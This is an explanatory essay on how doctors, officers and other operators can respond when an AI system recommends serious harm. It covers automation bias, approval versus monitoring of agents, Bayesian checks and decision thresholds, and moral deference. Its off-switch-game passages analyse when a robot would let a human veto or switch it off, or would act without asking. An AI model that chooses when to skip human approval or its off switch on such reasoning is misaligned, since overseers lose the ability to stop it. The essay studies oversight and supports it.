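# What human operators can do when an AI system recommends serious harm

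## Operators, harmful recommendations and the possible responses

AI systems advise people in hospitals, police stations, welfare offices and armies, and some of that advice would seriously hurt someone if followed. Suppose a patient is in pain after a hip operation. The ward's prescribing system recommends 50 mg of morphine by injection, ten times what the doctor on duty expected. That dose could stop the breathing of a patient who has never taken opioids. The doctor can give the dose, question the recommendation, ignore it or call someone.

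The doctor here is the *operator*, the person who receives an AI system's output and can act on it, reject it or pass it on. The hospital, which put the system on the ward and employs the doctor, is the *deployer*. The company that developed the system is the *provider*. The doctor can see the patient, the hospital can switch the system off, and the provider is best placed to find out why the system produced that number. A large part of the problem is that none of them can do all three.

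A *harmful recommendation* is an output advising an action that would seriously injure, kill or wrong someone, even if the action could be justified. For example, 50 mg of morphine might be the right dose for a cancer patient who has taken it for a year.

### Forms and situations

Some harmful recommendations are plain instructions, such as a drug and a dose. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment, proposed chemotherapy that did not suit the patients' conditions. Other recommendations take the form of risk scores or categories. Police in Durham, England, used HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers relied on these ratings when deciding whom to charge and whom to send to a rehabilitation programme, so the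 ratings worked as recommendations even though they named no action. A child-protection score works the same way once an office, by rule or by habit, seeks to remove children who score above some threshold.

A military system may rank buildings or people as targets, in which case the order of the list is the advice. Advice can also take the looser form of a conversation. The EDPS describes how Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British National Health Service practice, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. The patient received the advice, so the operator and the likely victim were the same person. An AI agent, a model that chooses its own steps and tools, may request approval to carry out the harmful action itself.

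The operator's response should depend on whether the output is wrong and, if so, why. The output may rest on a factual error. For example, a ward's software may have merged the records of two patients, one of whom has taken opioids for years. Correcting the record then removes the recommendation. In other cases, the action is wrong even though the facts are right. A system might accurately estimate a dying patient's pain and drug tolerance and recommend deep sedation, when the patient has asked to stay awake to see family. Rechecking the system's inputs will not expose that fault, because the system does not account for the patient's request. Some harmful actions may be justified, such as when a surgeon amputates a leg to stop an infection or an army carries out a strike that the laws of war permit. In these cases, the operator has to look for the justification, and rejecting the output because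 it is horrible could itself do harm.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for overseeing AI systems, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw part of this distinction. They ask overseers to detect inaccurate and inadequate outputs and to make judgments about justice and fairness. But these problems can all look identical on the screen, since the doctor sees "50 mg" in every case. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested doctors with deliberately unsafe doses, yet they concede that a dose far from the average could be better for some patients. A system that improves on current care must sometimes recommend what doctors would not have done.

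### Responses, from the narrowest to the widest

Complying is the easiest response at the moment of decision, and it is often right. But the record looks the same whether the operator agreed with the recommendation or accepted it out of habit. If operators accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the deployer has in effect automated the decision. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Any fault in the system then reaches the patient uncorrected.

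An *independent check* tests an output with information or judgment that does not come from the system or its data. On the ward, that means asking the patient about past opioid use or comparing the wristband with the chart. Such checks take time, and people readily mistake other things for them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement did not indicate accuracy, because the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not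 its assessments agreed. Neither assessment was an independent check on the other, because both came from the same model and could share its errors.

Doctors can make a similar mistake. Festor and colleagues tracked doctors' eyes and found that they looked at the AI's screen more often when it recommended an unsafe dose than when it recommended a safe one, but did not look at the patient's chart or monitor any more often. Only 19 doctors gave usable eye-tracking data, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A second reader helps if they reach a view without seeing the first reader's, and preferably without seeing the system's either. Even then, checking the facts does not settle whether the action is right, and the operator still has to act on the result.

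An operator *overrides* a system by deciding against its output in a particular case while keeping the system in use. Festor and colleagues measured how well doctors do this. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose drug doses, saw the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so even specialists under no time pressure rejected some good advice.

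Overriding a recommendation can also be risky for the operator. When Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019, advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above. An override also protects only one person. If the ward's software is merging records, the fault remains for the next patient, whose doctor may be too tired to notice it.

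*Escalation* passes a doubtful output to someone with more authority, time or expertise. In the sepsis experiment, doctors with under five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, and more experienced doctors 28% of the time. Counting requests for help as stops raises the share of unsafe recommendations caught from 83% to 92%, but this assumes the senior colleague would have said no. Escalation takes up a senior person's time while the patient waits in pain. It can also make it unclear who is deciding. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Escalation also adds no new information, only more authority, if the colleague looks only at the same screen.

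Refusing to take part goes further than an override, because the operator rejects the role as well as the output. An analyst, for example, might refuse to work on a target list at all. Refusal suits an operator who would object to the system's purpose even if every output were accurate. It can end the operator's career, and the system keeps running with someone else operating it. The deployer may learn nothing from the refusal unless the operator explains it to someone with the power to act.

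The broadest response is to suspend the system for a *system review*, an examination of why it produced a harmful output and whether it should stay in use. Operators can rarely order a review, but they can report the problem that prompts one. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist overrides the wrong output and corrects the report, while the clinical lead suspends the system for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. Their framework separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which can retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. An operator may keep correcting the same fault indefinitely if nobody reports it to the people who could repair it. Suspension protects later patients from the fault, but it also removes the system's good advice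 and doesn't settle how to treat the current patient. A doctor can address both problems by overriding the output immediately and reporting the fault afterwards.

*Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. Gaube and colleagues argue that an intervention can succeed only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action is workable in the circumstances. An override that requires ten minutes of forms is not workable in an emergency. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it, and its effect on operators depends on which decisions bring consequences. In the Polish offices, overriding the system seems to have drawn more scrutiny than accepting its recommendation. Staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare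 recipients, worked to targets for the number of notices, and the EDPS says that many processed them without proper review.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. The EU's AI Act names this bias as something overseers should be able to "remain aware" of, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines that passage. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that the bias produces. People commit an *error of commission* when they follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite evidence against it. They commit an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

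Skitka had 80 students perform a simplified flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did. Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses in 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

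*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same double effect in a task similar to the one in the invented ward. Correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Giving the 50 mg would be an error of commission. Overlooking a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared would be an error of omission, which is probably harder to guard against because nothing on the screen arouses suspicion.

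One countermeasure is *cognitive forcing*, a workflow that makes people think for themselves, for example by having them judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Earlier research reviewed by Mishra and colleagues found that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. The doctors in the sepsis experiment had all committed to their own doses before they saw the AI's, which may partly explain why they caught so many unsafe recommendations. Doctors who see the recommendation first could well do worse.

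The opposite error is to reject good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls the acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of all the advice they received. Correct advice accounted for 20.8 percentage points of that, and wrong advice for 9.7. Participants were more likely to reject wrong advice (about 39% of it) than correct advice (about 28%), but correct advice was three times as common, so most of the advice they overrode was correct. This is the effect of a *base rate*, meaning how often a condition (here, bad advice) occurs among all the cases a system handles.

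Military training does not seem to remove the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice (about 45%) more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Telling operators to be more suspicious can therefore lead them to reject more correct advice. If the system is usually right, this may do more harm than good, unless the rare errors are much worse than the common ones, as they are when a system recommends a tenfold dose of morphine.

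### Approving outputs and monitoring a system

Under *approval*, the system acts on an output only after the operator agrees to it, as when a doctor on a ward has to say yes before anything happens. Under *monitoring*, the system acts unless someone stops it. For example, an automatic pump might adjust a patient's morphine while the doctor watches a display, and if the doctor's attention lapses, the adjustment goes ahead.

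AI agents have made this an everyday choice. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A long task can call for dozens of approvals, and people start to tune them out. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test the company ran, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting a real patient might do better.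 Because these doubts apply equally to the start and end of a session, the fall in refusals is more informative than the overall rate.

Operators can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People may think harder about a plan, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

Monitoring spares the operator the prompts, but Gaube and colleagues note that humans are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. Experience may help. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a news report on a study by Anthropic, describes experienced users who let the agent run longer without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often. Monitoring also works only if the operator has time to intervene before the harm occurs, as a doctor does with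 a slow infusion but not with an injection. Anthropic made automated checks the default on its main subscription plans in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument and decision theory can help determine what an operator ought to do given certain odds and stakes, but the odds have to come from elsewhere. Laws and official rules establish who must do what, but not whether they do it. Controlled experiments are best at isolating a cause, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and can vary one thing at a time. However, participants usually know that nobody will die, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation suite cannot reproduce the competing demands of a real intensive care unit. Accordingly, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical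 diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal" and reserves "demonstrated" for stronger designs, and only for the setting studied. Records of deployed systems show how often working operators depart from real outputs, but a very high acceptance rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that the staff have stopped reading. Incident investigations can reconstruct the pressures on an operator almost minute by minute, but they mostly cover cases that ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often such things happen. Operators' and deployers' reviews of their own systems draw on data that outsiders seldom get, but the people who write them have a stake in the result.

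## How to weigh a harmful recommendation

A doctor who sees "50 mg" on the screen needs to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right and determine how likely it must be to justify giving the dose. The doctor can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, for the first and decision theory for the second. The ward figures below are hypothetical, but the method also applies to a military strike or the removal of a child.

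### Why an accurate system is often wrong about rare cases

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 patients need the very high dose. The system correctly recommends it for 9 of them, but also wrongly recommends it for 0.5% of the other 9,990, which is about 50 people. The system is right for about 99.5% of all patients, yet only 9 of its 59 high-dose recommendations, about 15%, are right.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer through odds. Before any recommendation, the odds that a patient needs the dose are 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 1,000. The system recommends the dose for 90% of the patients who need it and 0.5% of those who don't, so a recommendation is strong evidence, 180 times as likely for a patient who needs the dose as for one who doesn't. Multiplying the starting odds by 180 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 15%, which is still low because so few patients need the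 dose.

The chance that a high-dose recommendation is right therefore depends heavily on the ward. If the same system ran on a cancer ward where one patient in ten needed the high dose, about 95% of its high-dose recommendations would be right, though the screen would look the same on both wards. Recommendations are less reliable when few patients need the treatment, which is usually the case for drastic treatments.

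Tools that predict violence show the same pattern. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports that, on average, 41% of the people these tools flag go on to be violent, so most of the flags are false alarms. Of the people the tools clear, 91% do not go on to be violent. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews how base rates affect the predictive value of four of these tools.

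### What an independent check adds

Suppose the doctor now asks the patient about past opioid use and phones the family doctor. This check confirms 90% of right recommendations and 5% of wrong ones. It therefore confirms about 8 of the 9 right recommendations and 2 or 3 of the 50 wrong ones, so the probability that a confirmed recommendation is right rises to about 76%. If the check doesn't confirm the recommendation, the probability drops below 2%.

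| | Patients who need the dose | Patients who do not | Share who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| System recommends the dose | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| One independent check confirms it | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |
| A second independent check also confirms it | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

Suppose the doctor instead opens the patient's file and finds years of opioid prescriptions. If the software merged two patients' records, those prescriptions belong to someone else. The file would support the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the probability stays near 15%, although the doctor probably feels much more confident.

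A check is much less useful if it shares even some of the AI system's errors. Suppose half of the 50 wrong recommendations come from merged records, and the check confirms 90% of those because it draws on the same records. It confirms about 24 wrong recommendations along with the 8 right ones, so the probability that a confirmed recommendation is right rises only to 25%. A second AI system trained on the same data could fail this way. Before relying on a check, the doctor should ask what it would have shown if the recommendation were wrong.

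### How sure the operator has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right. Let *B* be the loss from wrongly holding back, which here is the suffering of a patient who needed 50 mg and did not get it. Let *H* be the harm of acting wrongly, which here is mostly the risk of killing someone. Compared with holding back, giving the dose gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth giving only if

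*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Doctors know this as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*).

If *H* is nine times *B*, the threshold is 90%, so a probability of 76% is not enough. At 76%, the expected benefit of giving the dose is 0.76*B* and the expected harm is about 2.2*B*. A doctor who withholds the dose will be wrong about three times in four, but withholding it is still the better policy because the harm avoided in the fourth case is greater than the benefit lost in the other three. Confirmation by two independent checks would justify the dose.

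By the same formula, an operator should sometimes follow advice that is probably wrong. If wrongly holding back were six times as bad as wrongly acting, the threshold would be about 14%, and the operator should follow even the unchecked recommendation. Giving an antidote with mild side effects for a suspected poisoning might be such a case.

In practice, it is hard to assign values to *H* and *B*, and the operator's values may not be the right ones to use. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In their version, doubling that weight doubles the threshold.

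Djulbegovic and colleagues also identify a problem with applying the classic formula to risk scores. The formula assumes that the probability and the stakes are separate quantities. When a score gives a child's probability of serious injury, the injury is both the event predicted and the loss at stake, so the formula would count it twice. Their alternative compares the risk of the outcome with a threshold, which is the harm of intervening relative to the harm of the outcome, divided by the fraction of bad outcomes that intervening prevents. Suppose removal harms a child a tenth as much as the injury would, and prevents half of such injuries. An office should then remove a child only if the risk of injury is above 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If removal did half as much harm as the injury, the threshold would be 100%, and no risk short of certainty would justify removal.

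### Delay, irreversibility and the cost of checking

A check is worth making only if the result could change the decision. With the threshold at 90%, a single check on the ward couldn't change it, because even a successful check only brings the probability to 76%, and the doctor would still hold back. Two checks could. Making both, and giving the dose only if both confirm it, is worth about a tenth of *B* per patient compared with holding back. The doctor should make them unless the delay, effort and risk outweigh that benefit.

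*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two probability thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. For the single check on the ward, testing is worthwhile between about 33% and 99% if the check itself causes no loss. If it causes a loss of a tenth of *B*, the range narrows to between about 41% and 98%. Larger losses narrow it further, until the doctor does better to decide without the check.

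Waiting for more information can do harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that more information can never hurt under certain conditions, which Neth (2025) sets out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Among other things, learning must have no downside of its own, it must leave the available options unchanged, and the decision-maker must be certain to revise their probabilities correctly. Delay breaks the first two conditions. While the doctor phones the family doctor, the patient stays in pain, and in a real emergency the chance to help may disappear.

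Waiting is usually better when an action can't be undone. A doctor who delays an injection can still give it ten minutes later, but can't reverse it once it's given, and the same is true of launching a missile. Acting now gives up the value of whatever the operator would have learned by waiting, so *H* includes that loss. Holding back can also be irreversible, as when a heart attack goes untreated, so this isn't a general argument for inaction.

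Often the best option is one the system did not offer. The doctor could give 5 mg, watch the patient's breathing and give more if the pain persists. A small dose does little harm if the recommendation was wrong, relieves some of the pain if it was right, and provides evidence about the patient's tolerance that doesn't depend on the software. A strike can't be tried on a small scale first, but a commander can sometimes send a drone to look at the target.

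### When doubt should spread to the system

A bad recommendation is also evidence about the system, whose error rate we have so far treated as known. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the ward's system is faulty. A faulty system would wrongly recommend the high dose in 5% of cases, and a sound one in 0.5%. An auditor checks a random case and finds this error. Since the error is ten times as likely from a faulty system, the chance that the system is faulty rises from 2% to about 17%. If a second random case shows the same error, the chance rises to about 67%.

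The deployer can put these figures into the threshold formula, where *H* is now the harm from suspending a sound system and *B* is the harm from leaving a faulty one running. At 17%, suspension is worthwhile if leaving a faulty system running is at least five times as bad as suspending a sound one. Many deployers of a system that can recommend fatal doses would presumably think it is.

This inference depends on how the auditor found the errors. A sound system will produce about 50 wrong high-dose recommendations in 10,000 cases, so someone who searches the whole log for a shocking example will find one whether or not the system is faulty. An example found that way is almost no evidence of a fault. Cases without the error also count as evidence. If the auditor finds two errors and 100 cases without the error, the chance that the system is faulty is back to about 2%. The inference also assumes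 that the two errors are separate events. If both come from one patient's merged record, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Overriding can cut off some of this evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a human who learns about the quality of an AI's proposals partly by watching what happens when the AI carries them out. When the human stops an action, there is no outcome to observe. Likewise, a doctor who refuses the 50 mg never sees what it would have done, so the hospital has to use the corrected record to establish later whether the refusal was right.

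### The objection that rules beat the people who override them

All this assumes that operators can judge when a system is wrong. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a reason to doubt this by comparing predictions from statistical formulas with clinicians' judgments. In 1996, Grove and Meehl described about 20 studies available by 1954. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one.

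*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a later meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgments of offenders' risk, also found that the tools' total scores predicted violent offending, and offending in general, significantly better than unstructured judgment. It compared the tools with people working without them, whereas an operator who departs from a tool's output has seen it first.

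Research in criminal justice also suggests that overriding a risk tool does not usually improve its predictions. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that when professionals adjusted an offender's risk level, the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending worse than the unadjusted ones. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, by Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, found that overrides by officers in the US federal supervision system did not improve prediction. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* summarises the literature similarly, reporting that decisions that depart from the scores tend to be less predictive and more conservative. It cites a suggested standard under which 5% to 15% of final assessments differ from the score, half of them upwards and half downwards.

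I would not expect a doctor's vague unease about a dose to do much better than an officer's vague unease about an offender.

 

But these studies measure accuracy, and an operator facing serious harm also has to consider the stakes. The doctor who holds back at 76% is wrong three times in four, so that policy would score badly in a study of predictive accuracy even though it prevents more harm than it causes. Caution can also serve the person deciding more than the person affected. For example, an officer who raises an offender's risk level may avoid blame for a later crime, while the offender is supervised more strictly.

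Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has broken a leg. The forecaster should drop the prediction, because the formula had no information about the leg. On the ward, a patient who says she has never taken an opioid, and whose wristband doesn't match the chart, is a broken-leg case. The false missile warning of 1983 was arguably another. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted it partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few missiles.

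Operators too often believe they have found a "broken leg", Meehl's example of a fact that justifies overriding a prediction. According to Cohen and colleagues, federal overrides exist because scores cannot always capture a person's unique characteristics. This is almost exactly Meehl's point, yet the officers' overrides did not improve prediction. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly decisive. An impression that a patient "doesn't look like" someone who needs morphine is neither, and the system may already have taken the underlying facts into account. Operators do best to override when they know a specific fact that the system lacks, or when the stakes are so high that the recommendation cannot meet the threshold for following it.

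### What a human veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the value of a veto mathematically, by working out when a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. In the model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Its goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how much the action would benefit her.

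If the human is rational and knows her own interests, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, because she will allow the action only if it benefits her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm, though the advantage is small when it is very confident of one outcome.

Neth illustrates this with an assistant that may book its user an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. The difference of 8 comes from her veto, which removes a 40% chance of a loss averaging 20.

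The result weakens once the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, they prove that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² measures the uncertainty in that estimate. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision tracks the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A veto is therefore most valuable when the robot is uncertain and the human judges well. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

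Neth shows that even a small rate of user error can make asking worse than acting without asking. If the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking a perfect user is worth 40.5. Asking becomes worse than booking once the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time. In the riskier case, with values from −40 to 60, asking remains better until the error rate reaches about 31%. A fallible user's veto can therefore be well worth having when an action is doubtful, even if it would make things worse when the action is safe.

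A veto can be much better than automation and still be worse than not using the system for a given purpose. On the ward, automatically giving the dose in all 59 cases would gain 9*B* and lose 450*B* compared with holding back every time, a net loss of 441*B*. If a doctor vetoed doses with the error rates from the sepsis experiment, stopping 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones, the net loss would fall to about 70*B*. Switching off high-dose recommendations altogether would avoid the loss entirely. Those error rates come from a different task, so the exact figure of 70*B* means little.

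The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It proves that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the pair can achieve the best possible result without the AI ever asking the human. Similarly, a check that reads the same faulty record as the AI has no new information to contribute. However, the proof assumes that the AI uses its information perfectly, and a real operator may still catch an error of reasoning in data that both can see.

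When an AI and its user have different information, the AI can do best by asking the user only in some cases. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the AI can see which version of the operating system its file-deletion code suits, but only the user can see which version is running. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. Asking every time earns 1 point on average, while running old code without asking and asking only about new code earns 1.75.

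Tong examines what happens when an AI has information about a danger that the human cannot see. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. A safe grab gains 430 points and a hazardous one loses 840, so by the threshold formula the operator should allow the grab if she is at least 66% sure it is safe. She is 70% sure, so she allows it. But the robot's sensors have detected that the shelf bracket is giving way.

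If the operator knows that the robot asks for approval only when it has found a hazard, the request alone is enough to make her stop the grab. If it asks every time, the request gives her no new information and she is back to her 70%. But selective asking works only for dangers that the system has detected, and a prescribing system that has merged two patients' records without detecting the error would not ask.

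## Moral deference and responsibility for the decision

The threshold formula needs values for *H* and *B*, and a system's values for these can differ from its operator's, as can its estimate of the odds. Suppose the system that recommended deep sedation for a dying patient did so with the patient's wish to stay awake on file. The doctor and the system would be using the same facts but giving the wish different weight. *Moral deference* means accepting a moral judgment because another person or a machine made it. A doctor who defers here would sedate the patient against their wishes, relying on a recommendation the doctor finds repugnant.

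### When shocking advice counts against the adviser

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) gives the example of a trusted doctor who recommends a generous spoonful of cyanide to cure a headache. Believing the doctor would be irrational, because even good testimony is only one piece of evidence, most people already know that cyanide is poisonous, and reliable doctors are sometimes tired, drugged or joking. Similarly, an operator can treat an abhorrent output as a sign of merged records or a badly chosen objective.

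But a shocking judgment can also be right. Phillips (2020), in a review of the philosopher Sarah McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, describes her example of someone who is sure that a behaviour is seriously wrong, then learns that a person they consider upstanding does it regularly. Depending on the details, it could be reasonable to think less of the person or to become less sure that the behaviour is wrong. A good moral adviser would have shocked the countless people who, as McGrath notes, understood the claim that slavery is unjust but would once have thought it obviously false.

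How much an operator should change their mind on a system's advice depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose an operator is 99.9% sure that a strike would be wrong, and the system answers 95% of such moral questions correctly, whether the right answer is to strike or not. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation to strike raises the probability that the strike is right from 0.1% to about 2%. To reach the 90% threshold from the morphine example, the system could make only about one mistake in 9,000 such questions. Showing with 95% confidence that it is this accurate would take roughly 27,000 questions without a mistake.

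The weak point in this calculation is the 99.9% certainty, since slaveholders were sure of themselves too. Still, most of the surprising moral conclusions that people now approve of were that someone should stop harming others. An operator can therefore reasonably require much less evidence to follow a system's unexplained recommendation against an action than to follow an unexplained recommendation for one, unless holding back is itself the grave harm.

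### Who would mark the answers

McGrath doubts that anyone could score such a test. In a passage that Sliwa quotes, McGrath argues that people have no independent access to the moral facts they would need to check an adviser's accuracy. People can check a weather forecast against the weather, but to check a moral answer they have to reason about the same moral question. Cholbi argues that to qualify as a moral expert, someone has to use knowledge of the correct or best moral theory. If so, judges who hold different theories could certify different experts.

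Sliwa replies that the missing check counts equally against the operator's own moral judgment, which nobody has calibrated either. People also trust each other's eyesight and arithmetic, though they can test these only by using eyesight and arithmetic. A listener needs only some reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question at hand, such as the adviser having judged well before or answered related questions sensibly. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* likewise doesn't rule out moral expertise. It attributes the suspicion of moral deference to its resemblance to deferring to a peer, who is no better placed to judge.

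A friend can meet Sliwa's standard more easily than a current AI system can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model's good answers in moral scenarios are not evidence of the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them, and that these models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model with a good record could therefore answer the next case from a different perspective. Sliwa also excludes controversial questions, on which equally sensible friends would give opposite answers. Whether to sedate the dying patient may be one of these, and another provider's model might well recommend leaving the patient awake.

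Comparing a model's choices with people's can reveal differences, but can't by itself show whose choices are worse. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), for example, found that nine language models, since superseded, differed systematically from people in choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on facts such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. A well-argued rationale from the system doesn't show that its recommendation is right either. McGrath points out that someone could start from the belief that we must occasionally kill at random, reason carefully until all their views fitted together, and still have no justification for them.

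A more useful record would track the cases where operators initially thought the advice was wrong. Reviewers who didn't know which answer came from the system could judge those cases later, with all the facts and plenty of time. The provider should not choose the reviewers. Such a record might justify taking the system's objections seriously, but few deployers would collect enough cases to justify deferring to it about whether to kill someone.

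### Whether acting well requires grasping the reasons

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) argues that being told the right answer, even by a source with a perfect record, doesn't usually give you *moral understanding*. Hills treats this understanding as a set of abilities, which include explaining in your own words why an act is wrong, drawing that conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same in similar cases where the details differ. An operator who does the right thing only because a system recommended it also doesn't perform a *morally worthy* action, because that requires acting for the reasons that make the action right.

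Critics reply that this doesn't make deference wrong. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that relying on testimony may be less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad. Sliwa describes Ron, an extremist who wants to kill a woman out of anger and asks his rabbi whether he may. The rabbi says no, and Ron should obviously listen, much as a colour-blind person should listen to others about colours. Hills concedes that some people do better to follow instructions than to rely on their own judgment. But no adviser in Sliwa's examples of good deference tells anyone to inflict grave harm.

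The operator's moral credit matters little to the person who might be harmed. Understanding why a decision is right matters more, for practical reasons. A doctor who knows why deep sedation suits one patient can see that the reason doesn't apply to another who has asked to stay awake. Understanding also makes accountability possible. McGrath (2023) observes that we expect people to give reasons for their moral views, which someone who has merely deferred cannot do. A doctor who has merely deferred can tell the family that the system recommended sedation, but cannot explain why it was right.

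*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people should treat AI outputs in expert domains as contributory reasons, weighed along with their other evidence, and not as a replacement for human judgment. Applied to moral advice, this means an operator should sometimes do what first seemed gravely wrong, if the system supplies a fact or argument that the operator can check and that changes the case, such as the fact that the patient withdrew the request this morning. If the act still seems gravely wrong after that, the system's recommendation alone is not enough reason to do it.

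### Artificial moral advisers

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that would give moral advice. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the software takes its principles from the user, within some basic moral limits. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". For example, it might tell someone who cares about animal welfare which restaurant to choose.

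Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to be counterintuitive and count this as a strength. A user who asks for utilitarian advice might hear that she should give half her income to charity. She could do that, give a third instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. The advice makes her reconsider, but she still makes the decision. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that other scholars also want such systems to encourage moral reflection rather than act as arbiters.

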